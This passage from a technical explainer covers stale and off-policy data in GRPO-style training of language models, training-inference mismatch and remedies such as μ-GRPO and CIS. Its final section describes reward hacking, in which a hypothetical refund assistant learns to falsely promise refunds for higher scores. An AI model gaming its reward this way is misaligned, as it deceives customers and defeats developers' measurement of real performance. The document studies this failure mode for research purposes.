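The token-level ratio looks by far the most sensible for the first response. For the second response, the token-level ratio gives a token full weight even though the current policy almost never writes the opening before it, and GSPO's ratio is only slightly lower.

### When the model no longer writes the beginning

That second case matters in training. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how many updates a single batch of responses can support. With the usual four or so updates, GRPO clipped only about four tokens in 10,000. They then had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems and trained it on those answers for 1,024 updates before it wrote new ones.

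With the standard limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping excluded more and more tokens from the update, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first, which shows that the old responses still contained useful information, but it collapsed partway through training.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. Each update used different answers, but the same frozen policy had generated them all. With loose clipping, hundreds of consecutive updates can therefore lower the probability of the kinds of failed answer that this policy tended to generate. In collapsed runs, the average probability ratio on tokens in negative-advantage answers dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

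They then marked a token as a trigger if it belonged to a failed response and its ratio had fallen below 0.0001. In separate runs with the loose limits, they excluded different parts of these responses from the update.

| Part left out of failed responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| The trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
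| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response, if it contains a trigger | Stable |

The extremely unlikely tokens contributed almost nothing to the update themselves, because the size of a token's update is |A| · ρ · ∇log π and their ratio ρ was below 0.0001. The damage came from later tokens with ordinary ratios.

Suppose the assistant used to open half its replies to refund requests with "Unfortunately", and many updates have cut this to one reply in 50,000. The ratio for that opening is 0.00004. If the old and new policies still continue the same way after "Unfortunately", each later token has a ratio of 1. GRPO then trains on the rest of the reply at full strength, as though the assistant still used that opening half the time. A full correction would weight those later tokens by 0.00004 as well.

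Tian and colleagues also prove that this mismatch between the two policies' prefixes can be arbitrarily large even when every later token has a ratio of 1. They don't prove that a mismatch must lead to collapse, so the masking runs are the better evidence. But those runs used one model, and masking the rest of a response removes many more tokens than masking the triggers. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from failed responses would show whether the tokens' position matters or only their number.

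The remedy, μ-GRPO (μ is the number of updates per batch), keeps the loose limits of 0 and 5. At every update, it also checks each failed response and ignores the whole response if any token's ratio is below 0.0001. Training has four rounds, each with newly written responses and 1,024 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with total training hours in brackets.

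| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 (22.7) | 18.3 (19.3) | 22.9 (18.6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 (20.5) | 25.5 (13.3) | 29.7 (12.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 (23.7) | 41.8 (17.9) | 48.0 (18.1) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 (61.9) | 60.2 (54.5) | 68.6 (51.3) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 (58.2) | 41.2 (23.6) | 48.2 (25.9) |

μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy that ordinary GRPO lost with such old responses. Compared with GRPO on fresh responses, it was clearly better on one model and clearly worse on Qwen3-8B, where it also took less than half the time. The differences of under a point on the other three models mean little, because Tian and colleagues tested each run every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. In a test on programming problems, μ-GRPO scored 38.6%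 and GRPO 39.3%, but μ-GRPO needed 46 hours instead of 99.

The remedy ignored only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model, and most of that came in the first round for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Loosening the trigger so that a ratio below 0.1 was enough to discard a response lowered that model's accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%. Removing the upper limit of 5 also lowered accuracy, to 43.6%, so some clipping was still necessary.

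### Logs from people and older models

A retailer that has run its assistant for a year has many stored conversations, some with replies from older versions of the assistant and others from human agents. These replies are all off-policy for the model it now wants to train.

For the older versions, the importance ratio is at least well defined. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) writes it for any policy that produced the data. But the retailer has to know the probability that the old version gave each token. It therefore needs to have stored those numbers at the time, or kept the old checkpoint together with its system prompt and sampling settings. (Even then, small numerical differences between the software that writes responses and the software that trains on them distort the ratios.)

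No ratio can make up for responses missing from the logs. If the old assistant had no refund tool, its conversations contain no refund calls, and no weighting of those conversations can show when a call would have succeeded. Tool use may also increase the difference between the old and current policies. Li and colleagues compared the two token by token and found less agreement in tasks where a model uses a search tool than in mathematics, which they attribute to the mixture of reasoning and tool calls.

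Human agents have no token probabilities. The retailer could train a separate model to imitate them and use its probabilities, but this might not help much. Suppose this model gives the agents' terse opening a probability of 0.9 and the assistant gives it 0.0001. The ratio is about 0.0001, so a successful human refund would barely change the assistant's probability of producing that token. Importance weighting estimates how to improve the assistant's current behaviour, whereas the retailer wants these logs because they show something the assistant doesn't do. Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation can use the logs without a ratio. Reinforcement learning can then continue on the assistant's own attempts.

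A more basic problem is that GRPO compares several responses to the same message, and logs of real conversations usually contain only one. The retailer would need another baseline, such as the average reward over many conversations, but that average would mix easy requests with hard ones.

Logs also stay fixed as the model improves. When Tian and colleagues made all 4,096 updates using a single batch of responses, μ-GRPO's accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when the model generated new responses three more times during training. The single batch came from the model's own starting checkpoint, so it was much closer to the policy being trained than human logs would be.

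### New prompts can leave GRPO with nothing to learn

The retailer could avoid all these ratios by letting the current assistant attempt refunds in a simulated shop. Every response would then be on-policy, but the prompts would still be unfamiliar, and the assistant might almost never succeed.

Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and GRPO samples eight responses to each prompt. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸ ≈ 92%, and such a group adds nothing to the update because all its rewards are equal. With 1,000 prompts and 8,000 responses, only about 77 groups would contain a success. The retailer would be paying for thousands of responses that have no effect, although the update wouldn't be biased or unstable.

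Increasing the group size helps slowly. With 64 responses, 53% of groups still contain no success, and reducing that to 10% takes 230 responses. Raising the success rate is much more efficient. If some supervised fine-tuning on example refunds raises it to 20%, only 17% of groups of eight contain no success. The same arithmetic applies when prompts have become so easy that nearly every response succeeds.

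GRPO gives a lot of weight to a rare success in a hard group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. Lambert mentions a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce these advantages to +0.875 and −0.125. The variant removes a bias towards prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, but it weakens the signal from rare successes.

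A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so GRPO usually has differences to train on even when every response fails. But if eight failed refunds have scores between 0.500 and 0.501, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size. GRPO would then be training on noise unless the scores reliably reflect which failures came closer to success.

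### The case for dropping importance ratios

Some recent methods train on old responses and don't weight them at all. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, examine a family of methods, including one called OAPL, that minimise

( β · log( π(y | x) / b(y | x) ) − A(x, y) )²

averaged over groups of responses written by the older policy b. The ratio still appears, but only inside a logarithm, and it no longer multiplies the update. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the logarithm is about 10 instead of 21,000. Minimising this error moves each response towards a particular log-ratio, A / β, and pulls it back if it goes beyond that. GRPO's clipping only stops pushing.

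Since the program can't raise the probability of every good response independently, the final ratio also depends on the requirement that all probabilities add up to 1. Sakhi and colleagues show that the policy at which this training settles satisfies

log ρ + τ · ρ = A / β,

where ρ is the new probability of a response divided by its old one, and τ is a number that makes the probabilities add up. If τ is zero, ρ grows exponentially with the advantage. For A / β = 5, it is 148. If τ is 1, ρ is only 3.7, so a few lucky responses can't take over the policy. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism, and they argue that it explains why these methods succeed without importance weights. If τ is negative, ρ exceeds even the exponential value, and a small error in the advantage can change it drastically.

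The choice of baseline decides which of these happens. On the model's own samples, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Without importance weights on old samples, it changes the policy that training is aiming for. OAPL's theoretical baseline leads to a negative τ in groups of realistic size, which should make it unstable. In practice, its developers computed the advantages with a much larger β than they used for the penalty, and this happens to move τ back towards positive values. Sakhi and colleagues propose to use

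A_i = R_i − mean(R) + β

instead, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

They compared this advantage with OAPL's theoretical one by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of four responses. With responses 32 updates old, OAPL's entropy and reward fell when β was small, while the new version kept improving at all three values of β, from 0.1 to 0.001. With responses up to 256 updates old, the new version again reached higher rewards, and its entropy was more stable.

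These experiments support the claim that a pessimistic target makes training without importance weights more stable. They don't show that dropping the weights is better than keeping them, because both of the compared methods drop them. The paper cites other work for that claim. Dropping the weights doesn't automatically make the target pessimistic, since OAPL's own formula doesn't do so.

Li and colleagues' method drops part of the correction in a less obvious way. It accepts each token with probability ρ / M, where ρ is the token's ratio and M is the largest ratio of any token at that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and the others keep their ratio. The accepted tokens alone are on-policy data, as Li and colleagues argue, but the mixture of accepted and other tokens is not. If the old assistant opened with a refund call half the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, a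 call has a ratio of 1.8, which is also M. The method therefore accepts every call and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1.8. The improvements they report in mathematics and search tasks may come partly from this weaker correction, which would fit Sakhi's argument.

This squared penalty could suit replies from an older version of the assistant, as long as the retailer still has their probabilities. Human logs remain a problem because the penalty also contains b, which the retailer doesn't have for replies written by people. Sakhi and colleagues describe a simpler objective that doesn't need these probabilities, for fine-tuning the model on the logged responses with more weight on those with higher rewards. They warn that with few responses per prompt, this can quickly concentrate the model's probability on the best examples in the sample. The assistant could then repeat a handful of the human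 agents' most successful replies.

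## How stale can the data be before training collapses?

Reinforcement learning usually trains on slightly old responses, even when they all come from the developer's own model. Responses vary in length, and if the trainer waits for the longest one in each batch, much of the hardware sits idle. Many systems therefore run asynchronously. One group of processors, the sampler, keeps writing responses while another, the trainer, updates the weights and occasionally sends the sampler a new copy. The staleness of a response is the number of updates the trainer has made since it last sent the sampler new weights.

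### Refresh interval times learning rate

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much staleness plain GRPO can tolerate. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 3B version on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 problems. The sampler received new weights every S updates, where S was 8, 16 or 32, so staleness rose from 0 to S − 1 and then dropped back to 0. Each run used one of four constant learning rates η. The runs had GRPO's usual clipping and a small KL penalty, but no other correction for old responses.

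They define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward on the training responses, and they use accuracy on test problems as supporting evidence. They call a run stable if it ends without a collapse. The table shows how many updates each combination lasted, and the results were identical for both models.

| S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
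| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which the product of S and the learning rate η was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. With S = 16 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, for example, the product is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and training collapsed after 160 updates. When η was halved to 10⁻⁷, training stayed stable. Raising S to 32 at that lower rate brought the product back to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and training collapsed after 320 updates.

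The optimiser (AdamW, a version of Adam) rescales the gradients, so each update moves the weights by an amount roughly proportional to η. The product S · η therefore indicates how far the weights can move before the sampler catches up.

For the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of S. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, refreshing the sampler every 8 updates instead of every 32 didn't delay the collapse. Lowering the learning rate did delay it, but only in proportion. A run at 2 × 10⁻⁷ lasts for five times as many updates as one at 10⁻⁶, but its steps are a fifth of the size, so it gets about equally far before it collapses.

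This agreement is less exact than it looks. All responses between two refreshes come from the same policy, so the researchers could only detect a collapse at a refresh. With S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the policy had already failed by the first refresh, but it could have failed at any point in the 32 updates before it. If all the runs share one true value, it lies between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

In a follow-up experiment with S = 32, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing at four learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸. This puts the boundary for S times the learning rate between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ in that setup. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on a different set of mathematics problems with S = 16. It collapsed at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, as the Llama models had, but took twice as long at each. The boundary may therefore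 vary less between models than the time to collapse does, although one value of S is weak evidence.

### Why a rising reward doesn't mean the run is stable

Suppose the retailer trains its assistant with S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and its setup behaves like the Llama runs. After 250 updates the reward has climbed and the engineers conclude that their settings work, but by update 320 the run has collapsed. In the 3B experiments, unstable runs could improve on both the training and test problems before losing those gains.

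Song and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. Old responses bias each update slightly. If the bias pushes the weights further in the direction they have already moved, the gap between trainer and sampler widens, which increases the bias. A refresh closes the gap but doesn't move the weights back, and they may continue in the same direction. The reward keeps rising as long as the weights remain in a region where the biased updates still mostly point towards higher reward, and falls once they leave it.

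They prove that, under certain conditions, the bias can't exceed a constant times S · η. Their model assumes the feedback and the region's fixed size, and they didn't measure either directly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* offers some independent support. In short runs with Qwen3-0.6B, the bias that one correction left behind grew in proportion to how far the trainer had moved from the sampler's weights. When the researchers halved the learning rate, the weights followed the same curve as a function of learning rate times number of updates.

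Song and colleagues tracked the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In runs far above the boundary, it stayed high for much of training. Near the boundary, it fell to about 0.05, much as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. A low value therefore doesn't rule out collapse in runs near the boundary, where developers most need a warning.

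A better test is a trial run long enough for a collapse to appear. If one of the retailer's runs collapses after 160 updates at 2 × 10⁻⁷, a run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ would need 400 updates to move the weights the same distance, so surviving 300 would prove little. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse search over S and η, then a check over the full length of the planned training.

The numbers themselves don't transfer to other setups. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, all the tasks were mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the researchers ran most combinations only once. When they repeated the 3B model at S = 32 with three random seeds, all three runs collapsed at the same refresh.

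### Why μ-GRPO tolerates so much more

In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, μ-GRPO made 1,024 updates before the model generated new responses. Multiplying 1,024 by even the lowest learning rate in Song's main grid would give about 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the largest product at which any of Song's Llama runs stayed stable.

The obvious difference is that μ-GRPO filters failed responses. Without that filter, training collapsed under the same loose clipping limits. Sakhi and colleagues' objective also worked with responses up to 256 updates old. So Song's boundary applies to plain GRPO, and a better objective can allow much older responses.

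But ordinary GRPO with the usual clipping limits survived 1,024 updates in Tian's experiments too, although it stopped improving early and ended several points lower. Song's runs used the same limits and collapsed at S = 32. Batch size could explain a little of this difference. Tian's gradients were noisier because each update used about 258 responses, compared with Song's 2,048, and in Song's model noise raises the boundary by drowning out the feedback. But an eightfold smaller batch makes the noise only about 2.8 times larger, far short of a factor of 40. The difference may also come from how the software computes the importance ratio, a question that arises even for responses that aren't stale.

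### Fresh responses can be off-policy too

The sampler usually runs on software built to generate text quickly, such as vLLM, while the trainer runs on software built to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which researchers call training-inference mismatch.

It happens because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions, and the two programs group them differently.

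The difference is tiny for most tokens. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but in place of "that", the trainer's first choice was a colon and a new line, with a probability of 56%. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, meaning their probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

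The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks are chosen, and this changes the input to every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the largest gaps grew as the two programs chose different subnetworks in more layers.

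### Training without the mismatch

To find out whether such small errors matter, Zhong and colleagues built a sampler called VeXact. It uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of additions, so its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. They then trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, using a simple policy gradient with one update per batch so that the data was never stale.

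With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on a set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the competition problems. Only the sampler differed, so this is good evidence that the mismatch caused the decline. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model without subnetworks, was also much more stable with VeXact.

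GRPO's importance ratio uses each token's old probability, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the sampler. Zhong and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-1.7B. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, it dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

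Recomputing fails because the ratio then compares the trainer only with itself. If the sampler gave a token twice the probability that the trainer did, the ratio still starts at 1, and the program never corrects for the difference. This uncorrected difference distorted the updates most for tokens with negative advantages.

Using the probabilities the sampler reports makes the denominator correct, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the model, while the sampler's version writes the responses. In the first ten steps of a test on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. Zhong and colleagues report that none did with VeXact. This is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one can easily disturb the probability of another.

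The usual monitoring could miss the problem. KL divergence estimates based on recomputed probabilities looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

### Numerical precision or optimisation?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is mainly an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with fresh responses and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The mismatch rose sharply and test accuracy collapsed around step 300. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. They reason that the size of the updates shouldn't affect the mismatch if it were only random rounding error.

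They also switched from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit number format that represents many values more finely. Training collapsed anyway.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to lower the learning rate during training, on a schedule based on response length. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, long before the collapse. Longer responses give small errors more chances to accumulate, and the paper derives an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. Each interval is 1.8 times the number of training steps completed when the response length surged.

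For the 4B model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving every 250 only delayed the collapse. For the 8B model, the surge came at step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so another developer would have to check it.

These results are consistent with the VeXact experiment. Removing the mismatch prevented the collapse in one set of runs, and taking smaller steps prevented it in another. Both would happen if rounding errors start the damage and large updates then amplify it. FP16 only reduces rounding errors, so its failure doesn't show that removing them completely would also fail. Zhang's runs had S = 1, so S · η was only 10⁻⁶, which would be safe by Song's rule. Staying below the staleness boundary evidently doesn't protect a run from other causes of collapse.

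It is less clear whether the mismatch itself grows during training. Zhang's indicator sums the gap over a whole response, so longer responses raise it even if the error per token stays the same. Length alone probably doesn't explain the rise at step 300, because the surge in length came 200 steps earlier. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found a constant numerical error of about 0.02 per token, measured in log-probability, when the sampler used 8-bit numbers. The error caused by staleness started much smaller and grew about a hundredfold. But those runs lasted only 40 steps and allowed at most 377 tokens per response, so they may have ended long before the trouble Zhang describes.

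### What each remedy changes

A developer can refresh the sampler's weights more often, slow the trainer down, change how much each token counts in the update, or make the sampler and trainer compute the same token probabilities when they have the same weights. These remedies address different parts of the problem, so they can be combined.

A fixed interval for refreshing the sampler may be too long at one stage of training and needlessly short at another. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes refreshing the sampler whenever the effective sample size of the token ratios falls below half the batch. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with arithmetic puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 33.4% to 57.6% after 40 steps of training on fresh responses.

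Ordinary importance sampling ended at 0.5% accuracy when the sampler kept its initial weights throughout. With the refresh rule, it averaged 36.6%, although one of its three runs collapsed. The researchers' own method, DLC, reached 51.9% with only one refresh per run. DLC clips the part of the importance ratio that comes from staleness and subtracts the average effect of the numerical error. Without refreshes, two of three DLC runs fell below the starting accuracy, so the correction wasn't enough by itself.

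Lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller, which helps against both stale data and numerical mismatch. But it slows learning, and too small a reduction only delays the collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that their learning-rate schedule also improved accuracy when they combined it with capped token ratios.

Training can correct the mismatch by multiplying each token's update by the token's probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. This ratio is occasionally huge, so most methods either cap it (truncation) or drop the tokens where it is too extreme (masking). Some apply the same rule to the whole response.

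GSPO takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clips that single number, so it keeps or drops the response as a whole:

s(y) = ( π(y | x) / b(y | x) )^(1/T),

where T is the number of tokens. If one token in a response of 1,000 is off by a factor of 2.7, s changes by only 0.1%. This prevents a single rounding error from dominating the update, but it also means that GSPO hardly corrects for that error.

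Yu and colleagues' method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), sets the cap for each token according to p, the probability the trainer gives it. A fixed cap acts mostly on unlikely tokens, even where the trainer's and sampler's odds differ no more than elsewhere. For example, if the trainer gives a token three times the odds that the sampler gave it, the ratio of their probabilities is 2.8 at p = 0.1 but only 1.02 at p = 0.99. CIS caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), which is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.23 at p = 0.9.

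They compared these methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics with the same recipe and three seeds. The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
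| Capped token ratio | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masked tokens (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

GSPO came second on the largest model, but on the smallest it erased the benefit of training. CIS had the highest average on all three models, though its lead over masking was mostly under a point. Yu and colleagues also varied the CIS setting on these benchmarks for Qwen1.5-MoE, and the default scored highest, so the comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage. The uncorrected runs still improved on the starting models, so the table shows differences in accuracy but gives little evidence about which methods prevent a collapse.

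VeXact removes the numerical mismatch between the generation and training programs by fixing the order of additions, but this makes generation slower. Zhong and colleagues also tried correcting for the mismatch instead. When they capped the token ratios and rejected whole responses on which the two programs disagreed too much in total, the reward closely tracked that of VeXact. However, they had VeXact to compare with, and they warn that choosing the thresholds without such a reference is largely guesswork.

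Some mismatches have simpler causes. If the sampler draws only from the likeliest tokens but reports their original probabilities, the ratios are wrong from the start. If the program surrounding the model turns a response into text and back into tokens, the trainer may receive a different sequence. The retailer's tool calls pass through such a program, so storing the original token numbers is an easy precaution.

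### Why the comparisons disagree

In Zhang's experiments, capping token ratios at 2 prevented the collapse, but masking tokens with ratios above 2 did not. Yu and colleagues found that masking worked better than capping on two of their three models. But Zhang trained a model without subnetworks, on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, until it collapsed, and Yu's masking rule had both a lower and an upper limit. Neither result shows which method the retailer should use.

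Different versions of PPO, the method from which GRPO takes its clipping, can respond differently to stale data. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that Marek and Ryabinin found PPO could train with stale responses, but in the paper's own test with Qwen3-0.6B, PPO's accuracy fell to zero. The paper attributes the difference to the reference policy used in PPO's probability ratio.

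Suppose the sampler's weights are 60 updates old, and the assistant's probability of opening with a refund call has risen from 0.01 to 0.3 since then. If the program divides the current probability by the sampler's, the ratio is 30 and clipping applies. If it divides by the trainer's probability just before the current batch, the ratio starts at 1, and clipping limits only the movement within that batch. The stale-data failure occurred with the second choice. The researchers tested the first only as part of DLC, so they didn't isolate its effect in plain PPO.

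This choice might also help explain why GRPO collapsed in Song's runs but not in Tian's. Song's formula divides by the probability under the policy that generated the response. If the software instead recomputed that probability with the current policy before each update, every ratio would have been 1, because each batch received only one update, and clipping would have had no effect. This explanation is speculative, but which probability the software uses is one of the first settings to check before applying a published staleness limit.

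### From old responses to new uses

Nearly all of these experiments keep the kind of prompt fixed while the policy changes. A retailer that starts using its assistant for refunds changes both, which makes the definition of collapse harder to apply. Suppose the assistant earns an average reward of 0.9 on deliveries and 0.1 on refunds. If refunds come to make up half of the prompts, the average reward drops from 0.9 to 0.5 although the model hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore track the reward separately for each use.

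The safe product of S and η could also be smaller for a new use, because it limits how far the weights move, and the same movement can change some responses much more than others. On deliveries, the assistant's behaviour may hardly change in 16 updates. On refunds, it has to go from almost never calling the tool to calling it routinely, so its responses may become outdated much sooner. None of the experiments measured this.

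The retailer could detect this by calculating the effective sample size separately for each use. When the ratios average 1, the effective sample size, as a share of the batch, is one divided by their mean square. Suppose refunds make up 5% of the tokens and have a mean square ratio of 10, while all other ratios are 1. The overall mean square is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 10 = 1.45, so the effective sample size is 69% for the whole batch, well above one half, but 10% for refunds alone.

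Ratios computed on old responses can't reveal every kind of drift. In the collapsed DLC runs without refreshes, the KL divergence looked normal on text the sampler had written. On the trainer's own responses, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below one in a thousand, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. Adding a new tool is likely to cause this kind of drift, because the old sampler rarely starts a call and so provides almost no examples of what the trainer now writes after one. It would make sense to refresh the sampler more often just after adding refund prompts, and to read some of the trainer's own responses during that period.

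The number of updates is a poor measure of age for stored customer conversations. Refreshing the sampler doesn't make a year-old log newer, and a log from human agents can't be dated in updates because no version of the model wrote it. If the retailer served an older version with 8-bit numbers but trains in a more precise format, the log combines the effects of old weights and different software. To separate these effects, the retailer would need both the old checkpoint and the probabilities recorded when the assistant replied.

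## What happens to the reward when the uses change?

Fresh responses and accurate importance ratios help an update raise the reward, but they can't make the reward correct. Suppose the retailer has solved its staleness problems and trains its assistant to handle refunds using the assistant's own responses. If the reward model was trained only on comparisons between courteous paragraphs, training the assistant may raise a score that has little to do with how well it handles refunds.

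### How training finds the errors

A reward model learns whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones in its training comparisons. If the preferred replies were usually longer and warmer, it may learn to predict preference from length and warmth. That rule fails on long, warm replies that are wrong, which may be rare in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted) as a form of distribution shift. Optimisation leads the policy to responses whose scores the preference data hardly constrain.

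Training selects for high scores, and a response can get a high score by being good or by being overrated. Rare scoring errors can therefore do harm in training, whereas they would do little if the developer only used the scores to rate typical responses.

Suppose the assistant makes a correct refund call in 10% of its responses. In another 0.1%, it warmly promises a refund but never calls the tool. The reward model gives 1 to a correct call, 2 to a false promise and 0 to everything else. The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The program keeps a false promise whenever the n responses include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for 10 responses, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

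Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. In the ideal case, the policy that maximises average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The table shows the result for the refund example as β falls and the penalty weakens.

| β | Average score | Correct refunds | False promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.6% |
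| 0.3 | 0.97 | 62% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 39% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The average score rises in every row, but the share of customers who get their refund rises at first and then falls almost to zero. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and an engineer who watches only the score can't see it.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

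For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init).

Here π_init is the starting policy, R is measured relative to that policy's average reward, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, no better than the starting policy's average.

Those round numbers show the shape of the curve better than its scale. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5, a divergence of 25, would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues tried values of n up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With a less reliable reward model, b is larger and the curve peaks much sooner. If b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 responses.

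For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d · (a − b · ln d), with different values of a and b. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would, but the gold reward at any given distance from that policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. It is consistent with the refund example, where the right β limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's mistake.

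Random noise in the scores and errors on unfamiliar responses both contribute to the curve. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, a gain of 2 in the score brings an average true gain of 1. Noise of this kind slows the rise in true reward but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Their example is a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, so it keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They didn't test this explanation separately.

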